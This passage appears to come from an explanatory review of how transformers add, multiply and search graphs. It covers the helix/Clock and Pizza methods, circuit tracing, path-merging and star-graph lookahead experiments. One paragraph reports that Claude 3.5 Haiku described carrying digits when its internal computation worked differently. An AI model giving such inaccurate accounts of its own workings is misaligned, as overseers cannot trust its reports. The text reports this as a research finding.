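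cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

and the matching one for the sine, sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β. Here the cosine comes to (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588) = −1 and the sine to 0, which are the coordinates of 180 degrees.

The circle with T = 100 gives the last two digits, since 36 and 59 hundredths of a turn add up to 95 hundredths. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbours are much further apart on the circles with smaller T. All four circles put 95 and 195 at the same point, so the model needs the component proportional to the number itself to tell them apart.

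Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this method, which they call the Clock, through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The feedforward parts of layers 14 to 18 combine these helices into one for the sum, and the feedforward parts of layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. All sums of two-digit numbers pass through the same stages, so larger numbers in this range require no extra steps.

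The addition step is the least certain part of this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation, so the trigonometric identity is only a hypothesis about how layers 14 to 18 combine the helices. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. The helix does not capture everything these models represent about numbers either. When the task was to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5 and drop the remainder, a general-purpose summary of the activations, equal in size to the helix, did better.

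### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues first proposed the Clock in 2023 to explain how one-layer transformers, which are much smaller than language models, learn modular addition. Zhong and colleagues named the method the same year in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They also found that some of these small networks use another method, the Pizza.

The Pizza starts by averaging the positions of the two numbers on the circle. By another standard identity, the average of the points at angles α and β has the coordinates

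cos((α − β)/2) · [cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)].

The average therefore lies along the line at half the total angle, and the network has to double that angle to find the sum. For 36 and 59, half the total is 270 degrees, which doubles to 540 and again gives 180. Averaging is easier for a network than multiplying coordinates, but it fails when the two points are opposite each other, because their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The network then has to use another circle to find the answer. Yip and colleagues showed in 2024 that the feedforward part of such networks doubles the angle by a form of numerical integration.

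Both methods represent numbers as points on circles and give the same answers, so finding the circles in a large model is not enough to tell which method it uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods that work together.

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic are also known for grokking, an abrupt change from memorising the training examples to solving new ones. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that the network usually becomes simpler inside at the same time. In Pythia-6.9B, heuristics instead developed gradually. However, the first checkpoint Nikankin and colleagues analysed was the earliest with good arithmetic performance, so they could have missed a sudden change before it.

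### Two paths to 95

*Circuit Tracing* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. The method replaces the model's feedforward parts with a component that imitates them but is easier to interpret. Its units, called features, tend to respond to recognisable properties of the text. The researchers then draw a graph of the features that contributed to a single answer.

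For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. The approximate path contains features for adding something near 57 and for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and it leads to a feature for sums near 92. In the exact path, which handles only last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. The last-digit features work like the addition table that children memorise, but the model gets the tens from the approximate path instead of carrying from the ones.

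When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the usual textbook explanation, but it does not match the graph.

Anthropic's researchers also found the feature for 6 plus 9 active in text that contains no sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the model's prediction of the year from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the model was using its addition table to predict the date.

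These graphs describe the imitation, which only approximates the original model, and each covers a single prompt. Interventions such as the one on the journal's date show that particular features matter, but not that the graph is complete.

### One adder for numbers, hours, days and months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested reuse more thoroughly in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82 per cent of the month questions, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions.

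Earlier work had found that language models arrange the months in a circle of 12 and the weekdays in a circle of seven. But to find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places around the circle of months.

The researchers showed this by swapping activations between the two kinds of problem. At each layer, they first searched for a small set of directions, at most 16, in which the model stores the result. They then ran the model on 6 + 8, saved its activations in those directions, and inserted them while it answered an unrelated question about months. When they did this at layer 18, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. On month questions, the swap worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

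The reverse swap is more revealing because it can distinguish 2 from 14, which both correspond to February. Activations from "six months after August" made the model answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. Across all such swaps, the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100 more than 60 per cent of the time, and it never answered with a month. The model had often found the right sum even when it named the wrong month, since 63 per cent of swaps from questions it got wrong still gave the right sum. It can fail when converting the sum to a month, such as turning 30 into June for "twenty months after October".

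Feucht and colleagues found that much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. Turning them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while turning off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for problems about hours, days and months were among these 28.

The neurons fall into groups that respond at regular intervals of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group finds the sum's position on the circle with that period. Two of the neurons deal only with odd and even. When the researchers turned off just these two, the model shifted some of its probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer, which have the wrong parity. This is direct evidence that the circles with short periods help the model distinguish neighbouring answers.

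The model may also use some of the neurons to carry out the multiplications in the Clock's identity. In the Llama models, each neuron multiplies two quantities that it computes from its input. For hours, days and months, about 17 of the 28 neurons computed one quantity from the starting point and the other from the interval. But in ordinary addition, all 28 used both numbers for both quantities, so the match with the identity is incomplete.

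Circles of 12 months or seven weekdays became readable at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had added the numbers. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how the later layers convert a sum of 14 to February.

### Do these accounts conflict?

A neuron that seems to implement a heuristic can be responding to a number's position on a circle. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to one position on the circle with T = 10 will respond to all numbers with a particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this as a rule about digits, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say that the neuron responds to position on the helix. Three neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe in Llama3-8B suggest how widely this explanation applies.

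| The neuron's rule | Answers whose scores it raises most |
|---|---|
| The sum has a 6 in the tens place | 164, 163, 464, 363, 63, 364, 963, 263, 663 |
| The sum lies between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256, 250, 257, 252, 251, 258, 259 |
| The difference is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608, 768 |

The numbers in the first row all end in 63 or 64, as they would if the neuron responded to one position on the circle with T = 100. The second neuron must also use some information about the number's overall size, which the helix contains, because the circle alone would make it raise 154 and 354 as well. The third neuron does not fit this explanation, because the answers it raises most are all multiples of 16, and none of the circles found so far has a period of 8 or 16. It supports the view of Nikankin and colleagues, who accept that models use periodic codes but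 regard them as only part of the mechanism.

The accounts disagree about whether the model computes the sum before it chooses an answer. In a pure bag of heuristics, each neuron could detect its own pattern in the two inputs and promote its own set of answers, without the model ever representing the sum. The swaps between months and numbers are hard to explain that way. If a rule led directly from "six" and "August" to "February", a swap would not be expected to make an addition problem come out as 14. Llama-3.1-8B, at least, seems to store a sum that several tasks share.

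Whether this reuse shows that the model has an algorithm depends on what "algorithm" means. The model converts the inputs to numbers, adds them and converts the result back. This is an orderly procedure whose parts serve several purposes, which is evidence against the model having separate rules for each type of question. But the addition step can be a collection of memorised cases. The feature for 6 plus 9 is an entry in a lookup table, and Claude 3.5 Haiku uses it for dates as well as sums. None of these studies found a procedure that would work for numbers of any length, as column addition does.

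The models' errors, which Nikankin and colleagues contrast with the reliability of a true algorithm, do not settle the question either, because a network that adds angles with some noise will also make mistakes. A better test would be to disturb the position on one circle and check which wrong answers become more likely. The experiment with the two parity neurons is a small test of this kind, and its result fits a periodic code.

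Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a model can contain both simple heuristics and more general mechanisms, so the useful question is which of them handles a given task. The evidence on addition fits this view. The mixture may also differ between models. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Google's Gemma-2-9B, need some way to combine the digits, and both Nikankin's and Kantamneni's groups expect that their findings may not apply to these models.

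### Multiplication

Multiplication is harder than addition for these models, even when the answer is a single token. In tests by Nikankin and colleagues, Llama3-8B got 84 per cent of such products right, compared with 97 per cent of sums, though Llama3-70B got 99 per cent of products right. The components that the researchers selected also explained Llama3-8B's behaviour less well on multiplication, with a faithfulness of 0.90, even though they included more attention heads.

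Products of longer numbers involve much more work than sums. In 234 × 567, the hundreds column collects three products of single digits: 4 × 5, 3 × 6 and 2 × 7, or 52 in total. In general, if a_i and b_j are the digits counted from the right, starting at zero, column k starts with

c_k = sum of a_i · b_j over all pairs with i + j = k.

The column then receives a carry from the right, so its full total is s_k = c_k + ⌊s_(k−1)/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The last digit of s_k goes into the answer. For 234 × 567, the column sums from right to left are 28, 45, 52, 27 and 10. With the carries, they become 28, 47, 56, 32 and 13, which gives 132,678.

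A carry in addition is always 0 or 1, but a carry in the multiplication of two n-digit numbers can reach almost 9n, so the simple rule about columns that add up to 9 no longer works. The middle columns are the hardest because they combine digits from the whole length of both numbers.

Multiplication can even solve the light switch problem. The sequence 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 contains five presses. Written as a number and multiplied by a row of eight ones, it gives

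10,110,101 × 11,111,111 = 112,334,454,432,211.

The middle digit is 5, the number of presses, because the middle column adds up all eight symbols. For longer sequences, zeros between the digits keep the columns from overflowing. Any method that multiplies numbers of every length can therefore also count. The result of Furst, Saxe and Sipser then implies that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size need majority gates to multiply. Such circuits can multiply when they have these gates, so multiplication is in TC0. The known limits on fixed-depth transformers therefore do not rule out multiplying long numbers in one pass.

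Training may still fail to find the method. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the insides of transformers and identified long-range dependencies as the difficulty. These dependencies arise because a digit in the middle of the product depends on many pairs of digits, some of them far apart in the input, and on the carries from every column to its right. A language model that writes its answer from left to right also has to produce the first digit first, although a carry from the far right can change it.

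Worked examples in the training data include each partial product and running total. Training data with only questions and answers includes just the final digits, so the model has to learn useful intermediate totals without examples of them.

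## Finding paths in graphs

Adding numbers or composing permutations takes a fixed series of steps, and a network only has to carry them out in fewer rounds. Finding a path also requires choosing between steps. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges. In a directed graph, each edge leads only one way. In the usual test, a network reads a shuffled list of edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the vertex that comes after the start on a path to the goal. Several vertices may be one edge away from the start, and the right choice depends on where the edges beyond them lead.

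Many planning problems amount to finding a path in a graph. In the stacking puzzle Blocksworld, for example, each arrangement of blocks is a vertex and each legal move is an edge. Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* that proofs in a simple logic work the same way. Suppose we know that Alice is a mammal and want to prove that she can shiver. The rule "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice is warm-blooded" is an edge, and it is a useful next step only because another rule leads from warm blood to shivering. A rule about her fur is just as valid but doesn't lead to the goal.

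Graphs also let researchers set exactly how far ahead a network has to look.

### Measuring lookahead

The lookahead of a problem is the number of steps ahead that must be worked out to choose the next step correctly. Take a graph with two branches leaving the start:

- Start → A1 → A2 → A3
- Start → B1 → B2

The goal is A3, so the right next step is A1. A search can confirm this either by following the A branch for three steps to the goal or by following the B branch for two steps and finding that it ends, which leaves A1 as the only option. The shorter check takes two steps, so the lookahead is 2. If the B branch had one more vertex, the lookahead would be 3.

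Saparov and colleagues define the lookahead as

L = min(|P|, max |W_i|),

where |P| is the number of edges on the path from the start to the goal, and the |W_i| are the lengths of the other paths that leave the start and share no later vertex with P. The formula uses the longest of these other paths because choosing by elimination requires ruling out every wrong branch.

### Training data that require lookahead

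Random graphs rarely require much lookahead. The "naive" generator that Saparov and colleagues tested lines up the vertices, gives each one incoming edges from one to four earlier vertices, and then shuffles the names. Most of the resulting problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and in graphs of 41 vertices a lookahead above 6 almost never occurs. When the lookahead is 1, either the goal is next to the start or every wrong neighbour is a dead end. A network can solve all such problems by checking only for these two cases.

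The "star" generator places the start at the centre of several chains of equal length, with the goal at the end of one of them. The length varied between examples, which matters because transformers can fail to learn the task when the lookahead is always the same. Star graphs still contain regularities that a network can exploit. The start is the only vertex with no incoming edge, and every other vertex has exactly one, so only one path leads back from the goal.

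The "balanced" generator removes these regularities. It picks a lookahead L at random, builds a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, and adds one or more wrong branches that are at least as long. It can also attach a chain that leads into the start, and it adds vertices with several incoming and outgoing edges, so that counting a vertex's edges reveals little. Two 20-edge branches that share a start use 41 vertices, so 20 is the largest lookahead for graphs of that size.

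Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on each kind of data, using 883 million examples and one attention head per layer. Each position could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, unlike in a language model. The network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy on larger lookaheads, even a lookahead of 5, which occasionally appeared in its training data. The network trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. Training on balanced graphs gave nearly perfect accuracy on all three kinds.

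Another network was trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12. It also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no larger ones, so it had not learned a method that works for any lookahead.

### Merging reachable sets

Six layers are too few to follow 20 edges one per layer. Saparov and colleagues found that the network instead builds up the set of vertices reachable from each vertex, working on all vertices in parallel. They call this method path-merging.

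Suppose the two branches of the earlier graph each run five edges from the start, one to A5 and the other to B5, and A5 is the goal. The table shows what an ideal version of the method would store for four vertices.

| Vertex | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 | A2, A3 | A2, A3, A4, A5 |
| A3 | A4 | A4, A5 | A4, A5 |
| B1 | B2 | B2, B3 | B2, B3, B4, B5 |
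| B3 | B4 | B4, B5 | B4, B5 |

The first layer joins the two ends of each edge. In the second layer, the position for A1 attends to A2, the farthest vertex in its set, and adds A2's set to its own. In the third layer, the farthest vertex is A3, whose set already contains A4 and A5. The network can then choose A1, because the goal is in A1's set and not in B1's. Each merge can double the distance covered, so l layers cover up to 2^(l−1) edges, or 32 for six layers. The method also works in reverse, with each position storing the vertices that lead to it.

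Path-merging, like the tree of composed moves, joins short stretches into longer ones. In the scan over permutations, the next piece is always a fixed number of positions to the left, but the edges of a graph arrive in random order, so attention has to find the next piece by matching vertex names. Path-merging also computes reachable sets for vertices irrelevant to the question, and it is debatable whether such a method counts as search.

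### Reconstructing the method from a trained network

Saparov and colleagues analysed the trained networks one input at a time, in five steps:

1. Run the network and record its activations, attention weights and prediction.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight that feeds the answer to zero and then to a large value. Mark the weights whose change lowers the prediction's score.
3. Repeat this in the earlier layers, marking the weights that affect either the prediction or the attention already marked in the last layer.
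4. For each marked weight, replace one vertex name or blank out one position code in the input, and check whether the attention score changes. This identifies the information that the attention depends on.
5. Starting from the first layer, work out what information each position holds. Keep only the attention steps that this information accounts for and that contribute to the answer.

The result is a diagram showing what each position copied and from which other positions. Saparov and colleagues counted an input as explained by path-merging if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges led from that vertex to the final position. They analysed 100 inputs for each lookahead. Path-merging explained almost all of them in the well-trained networks, but not in an untrained control network.

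Each link in these diagrams comes from an intervention, but Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't rule out other methods or heuristics operating at the same time. The analysis is also practical only for small networks, because with six layers and an input of 128 tokens, it takes about 98,000 forward passes per input for every feature changed.

Many of the merges were not maximal, meaning they combined smaller sets than the largest available at that layer. In the table, A1 would make such a merge in layer 3 if it gained only A4 instead of both A4 and A5. Saparov and colleagues point out that the network had more layers than it needed for the largest lookahead, so training did not push it to use each layer fully. They say this is why training on lookaheads of up to 12 did not carry over to 15. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training a network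 with no spare layers.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

For each maximum graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks on 236 million balanced examples. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training data fell towards zero.

Making the network larger did not help. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to get from the plateau to the solution. Networks with the position codes and one-way attention of current language models had the same difficulty, as did networks that read the edges as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

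In experiments by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers often failed to find a solution to the search problem within a fixed amount of training, although the same architecture can represent one. The researchers conclude that standard training is unlikely to produce robust search in future transformers, however large, but this goes well beyond the evidence. They also acknowledge that much larger networks might behave differently, and suggest looped layers or a curriculum as possible remedies. A curriculum would have to add something to the balanced data, which already mix short and long lookaheads, perhaps by starting with smaller graphs.

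### Climbing a tree from the goal

A transformer can learn a more sequential method when the graph is a tree. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer network to write the path from the root of a binary tree to one of its leaves. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 vertices each, the network gave the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 unseen trees.

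Each vertex in a tree has only one parent, so the easiest way to find the path is to start at the goal and climb to the root. The network's first layer copies the source of each edge to the position of its target, and copies the goal to the final position. Each of the other five layers can then look up the parent of the last vertex reached. If the path is Root → A → B → C → Goal, the second layer finds C, the third finds B and the fourth finds A, which is the right next step from the root.

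This method, called backward chaining, covers one edge per layer, so the depth it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. Unlike path-merging, it isn't a computational shortcut.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping an attention head's output between two trees that had the same vertex at the relevant height above the goal but could differ elsewhere. If the head supplies only that vertex, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance.

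Longer paths require more than five layers of climbing, so the network works partly in parallel. It also climbs from several other vertices and stores the resulting pieces of path at positions that hold nothing else of use, such as commas. Later layers join the pieces. For example, a stored path from A to B can extend a path from B to the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these positions after layer 4, which had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect on paths of five edges, and a large effect on longer paths.

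The last two layers also apply a heuristic that favours non-leaf children. Long paths in these random trees have few side branches, so a non-leaf child is often a good guess. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although training used shuffled lists.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can represent a method for finding paths in trees if it can write out its steps. To give the path from the goal to the root, it writes one parent after another. To give the path from the root to the goal, it first writes the goal-to-root path and then reverses it.

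### Choosing the nearest edge

A tree has only one path between any two vertices, but other graphs may have many, of different lengths. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten vertices. Accuracy reached 99.42 per cent on graphs not in the training data. One-layer networks could not learn the task.

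The network seems to assign each edge a location, with well-connected edges close together, and to pick the edge nearest the goal. The researchers found no sign of the standard step-by-step algorithms.

The locations resemble a spectral embedding, a construction from graph theory. It starts with the line graph, which has one vertex for each edge of the original graph and connects two vertices if their original edges share an endpoint. The line graph defines a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(d_i·d_j) wherever vertices i and j are connected, and 0 elsewhere, where d_i is the number of neighbours of i. The coordinates come from the matrix's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the matrix only rescales. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero scale factors change least between neighbours.

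For five vertices in a row, the first such eigenvector gives the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5 the coordinates 0.58, 0.41, −0.41 and −0.58. To get from vertex 2 to vertex 5, the method compares the two edges at vertex 2 with the edge at vertex 5. Edge 1–2 is 1.15 away from edge 4–5 and edge 2–3 is 0.99 away, so the next step is along edge 2–3 to vertex 3.

In a network with four attention heads, the distances between edges after the first layer had a correlation of 0.92 with the spectral distances. Heads in the second layer attended to the edges at the current vertex and at the goal. Cohen and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that uses the same method, and it found the shortest path in 99.32 per cent of the tests. This score is somewhat generous because one coordinate was enough for only about 80 per cent of the graphs, and the researchers increased the number for the rest.

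They also predicted when the network would fail. A graph of ten vertices can have up to 45 edges, so a network whose vectors contain fewer than 45 numbers cannot hold the whole matrix. Networks with a width of 64 or more learned the task, while one with a width of 32 learned it only when graphs had 25 edges or fewer. But any method that needs a separate number for each edge would lead to the same prediction. The correlation is also weak evidence for a spectral method, because other ways of placing nearby edges close together would produce similar distances. The researchers did not change an edge's location to test whether the path would change.

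### One graph stored in the weights

In all these experiments, each prompt contained a new graph. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers on example paths through a single graph. The test prompt gave only a start and a goal in that same graph, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about the graph in training.

Two tables are enough to choose each next step on a path to a goal vertex t. The adjacency table has A(i, k) = 1 if an edge leads from i to k, and the reachability table has R(t, k) = 1 if t can be reached from k. From vertex i, any k with both entries equal to 1 is a valid next step. One transformer layer can find such a k if its weights contain both tables.

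Wang, Shen and colleagues found approximate versions of both tables inside trained one-layer networks. Almost all the attention went to the goal, which determined the reachability scores. The networks then added these to the scores for the current vertex's edges.

The reachability table was incomplete because it included only routes that appeared in training. Suppose the training paths include A → B → C and C → D → E, but none of the paths to E goes through B. E can be reached from B, but the table doesn't record this, so if A has another neighbour, the network has no information that favours B on the way to E. Accuracy was much lower on problems that required joining several training paths in this way, and networks with six layers and six heads had the same weakness.

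Wang, Shen and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of current transformers. However, path-merging makes this kind of inference when it combines "A3 can be reached from A1" with "A5 can be reached from A3". The networks that learned path-merging were given a new graph in every prompt, so stored routes were useless. When the graph is fixed, a network can do well in training by storing the routes it has seen.

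The paper's own explanation is also based on training. A model reaches the lowest training loss by reproducing how often each vertex came next in the example paths, and these frequencies do not include the joined routes.

### How many layers a distance requires

Results from parallel computing can be used to estimate how deep a transformer must be to find paths in a graph. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) compare a transformer to a group of machines that each hold a small part of the data and exchange messages in rounds. They prove that a transformer with R + 1 layers can reproduce R rounds of this process, and that the machines can reproduce a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its depth.

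Known methods for such machines therefore also work for transformers. For example, a transformer with depth proportional to log(D) can determine which vertices of a graph are connected, if no two connected vertices are more than D edges apart. Its width can grow much more slowly than the graph.

Fewer layers are probably not enough. Suppose the task is to tell one ring of N vertices from two separate rings of N/2. Every vertex has two neighbours in both cases, so any small part of the graph looks the same in both. Computer scientists conjecture that the machines need a number of rounds proportional to log(N) to tell them apart.

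*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) shows that, if that conjecture is true, a class of graph problems requires logarithmic depth. A shallower transformer could solve them only if its width grew about as fast as the graph, or if the number of extra blank tokens grew faster than any polynomial.

Trained networks can come close to the limits of their depth. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes simplified transformers that learned to tell whether two vertices are connected. With L layers, they were more than 99 per cent accurate for vertices less than 3^L edges apart and unreliable for vertices farther apart. The limit is nine edges for two layers and 27 for three.

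A layer can triple the distance covered because attention can match two vertices whose reachable sets overlap. These vertices may be up to twice the current distance apart, and copying the second vertex's set extends the first vertex's reach by the current distance again. These networks used their layers more fully than the six-layer networks that merged paths, perhaps because they had fewer layers. Even so, training produced a mixture of the exact algorithm and a heuristic.

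### Writing out the search

A network can also spread its work over many forward passes by writing down the vertices it has visited. Saparov and colleagues tried two formats. In depth-first search, the network follows one branch until it ends, then goes back to the last vertex with an unexplored branch. In selection-inference, it alternates between choosing a visited vertex that has an unvisited child and naming that child.

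These formats made the task easier, and three layers were enough to learn depth-first search at every graph size tested. But training still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks learned depth-first search from fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that using them did not reduce the total.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) worked out how large each layer must be to perform depth-first search. They measure size as the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision. On graphs with N vertices and many edges, the size of a one-layer transformer must grow at least as fast as N², while N·log(N) is enough with two layers.

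The difference arises because the source and target of an edge are separate tokens. A single attention layer cannot find an edge by its source and read off its target, so in the worst case the final position has to receive information about every edge. In a two-layer network, the first layer can copy each source to the position of its target, as in the network that climbs trees. One head in the second layer then gives a high score to unvisited children of the current vertex, and another gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from, so the search moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise goes back.

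Additional layers let the network look ahead. With k layers, where k is at least 3, it can prioritize children on a route that reaches the goal within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. This is two steps for three layers, nine for six and 129 for ten. Each extra layer doubles the radius of the stored reachable sets, much as path-merging does. These sets establish only whether the goal is within range, not which child is closest to it, so the search may miss the shortest path. The theorem also does not guarantee fewer search steps in the worst case.

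Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer version. Their training data consist of one small graph with its vertices renamed in every possible way, and the trained network can search any graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment, errors on 300 random 16-vertex graphs decreased at the predicted rates.

The proof assumes that the first layer already copies as needed and that the second starts from specially chosen weights. The networks that struggled with larger graphs had to learn all their layers from scratch, so the two results do not conflict. The proof also does not cover the layers that provide lookahead, so it leaves open whether training would find them.

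## Star graphs: when training fails to discover lookahead

The networks that learned path-merging were trained on a mix of short and long lookaheads. A harder test is to train a network only on problems of a single depth, so that it has no easier ones to learn from. Researchers do this with star graphs whose branch length never changes. A person can solve a small star graph at a glance, but a transformer trained in the ordinary way often does no better than guessing.

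### One hard step

In a star graph, k branches of m edges each leave the centre, and the network has to give the path to the goal at the end of one of them. Here is an instance with two branches of three edges, whose vertices have random numbers as names:

- 5 → 3 → 7 → 2
- 5 → 9 → 4 → 8

The network reads the edges in shuffled order, such as 7→2, 5→9, 4→8, 3→7, 5→3, 9→4, followed by the centre, 5, and the goal, 8. The answer is the path 5, 9, 4, 8.

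Only the step from 5 to 9 is hard. Vertices 3 and 9 look alike, since each has one edge coming in and one going out, and both branches are equally long. To choose between them, the network has to connect 9 to the goal through 4. The remaining steps are easy because only one edge leaves 9 and only one leaves 4. A network that picks one of the k branches at random and follows it will give the whole path correctly one time in k.

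The first step is also easy to find by working backwards from the goal. The only edge into 8 comes from 4, and the only edge into 4 comes from 9. In general, finding the right first vertex this way takes m − 1 look-ups.

### The Clever Hans cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed this task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to expose a weakness in how language models are usually trained. Under this method, called teacher forcing, a model predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written something else itself. In the example, the network predicts 4 after seeing 5 and 9, so it only has to find the edge that starts at 9 and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

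The network learns the cheat early because it is so simple, and from then on the later vertices on the path provide almost no training signal. Read from right to left, those vertices give the backward solution, so the network loses the most useful guidance in the data. It must learn the first step from a single token, which it can predict correctly only if every look-up in the chain is right. If each of four look-ups could be any of ten candidate operations, there are 10,000 combinations, and getting three of the four right does not improve the prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the search takes exponential time under certain assumptions about the learner. Their result suggests that gradient descent will also have trouble, but does not prove it.

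The researchers trained transformers and the recurrent network Mamba on 200,000 star graphs. The networks fitted the training data, but on new graphs of the same shape they gave the right path only about one time in k. To check for the cheat, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre as the first step. The networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the goal was there. When the networks had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, even those trained from scratch learned the task.

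In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) removed the cheat by asking for only the first vertex. A six-layer transformer still failed in all 11 runs for each number of branches from two to five, so the cheat can't be the direct obstacle. This result is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's account, in which the cheat uses up the guidance from the later vertices, because this test omits that guidance from the start. But it leaves open why the goal alone is not enough.

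Frydenlund's other experiments suggest that much of the difficulty lies in reassembling the branches from scattered edges. When the edges of each branch stayed together in order and only the order of the branches varied, the network learned the two-branch task in every run but the five-branch task in only one of 11. When the centre and goal also came before the list of edges, it learned the task in every run with up to five branches. With fully shuffled edges, neither putting the centre and goal first nor letting the network attend in both directions while reading the graph made a difference.

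### How deep a strategy can training find?

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how much lookahead a network can learn when every training problem has the same depth. Each network was trained on star graphs with a fixed number of branches and a fixed branch length, and only to predict the first vertex on the correct branch. The networks were a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch and several pretrained language models fine-tuned (trained further) on this task.

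Chance accuracy depends on the number of branches, so the researchers converted accuracy to a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Skill is measured on a scale where guessing among the centre's neighbours scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. An accuracy of 70 per cent is a skill of 0.4 with two branches, but 0.67 with ten. A model has "latent planning capacity" at depth m if, for at least one of five branch numbers (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10), its skill is above 0 and guessing would match its accuracy at most once in 100,000 times. The researchers increased m until a model failed this test.

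| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer | 100,000 training examples, from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 examples | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 examples | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 7 |

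The small transformer succeeded at three steps, which is compatible with the earlier failures because those were on branches of four edges or more. It also failed at four edges, even with 16 or 32 layers, more attention heads or wider vectors. A 32-layer network has more than enough layers to trace four edges at one edge per layer, so the failure does not come from a lack of depth.

Training went through two stages. The network first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which raised its accuracy to chance. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance while it memorised the training graphs. With ten branches, the small transformer did not complete even the first stage. The fine-tuned language models always completed it, so size helped them handle more branches.

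Size seems to have helped much less with depth, but the models are hard to compare because Xu and colleagues gave the largest ones the fewest examples, to save money and computing time. GPT-4o had only 100, which seems too few to learn a five-step method from nothing. More probably, fine-tuning drew out an ability that pretraining had largely supplied.

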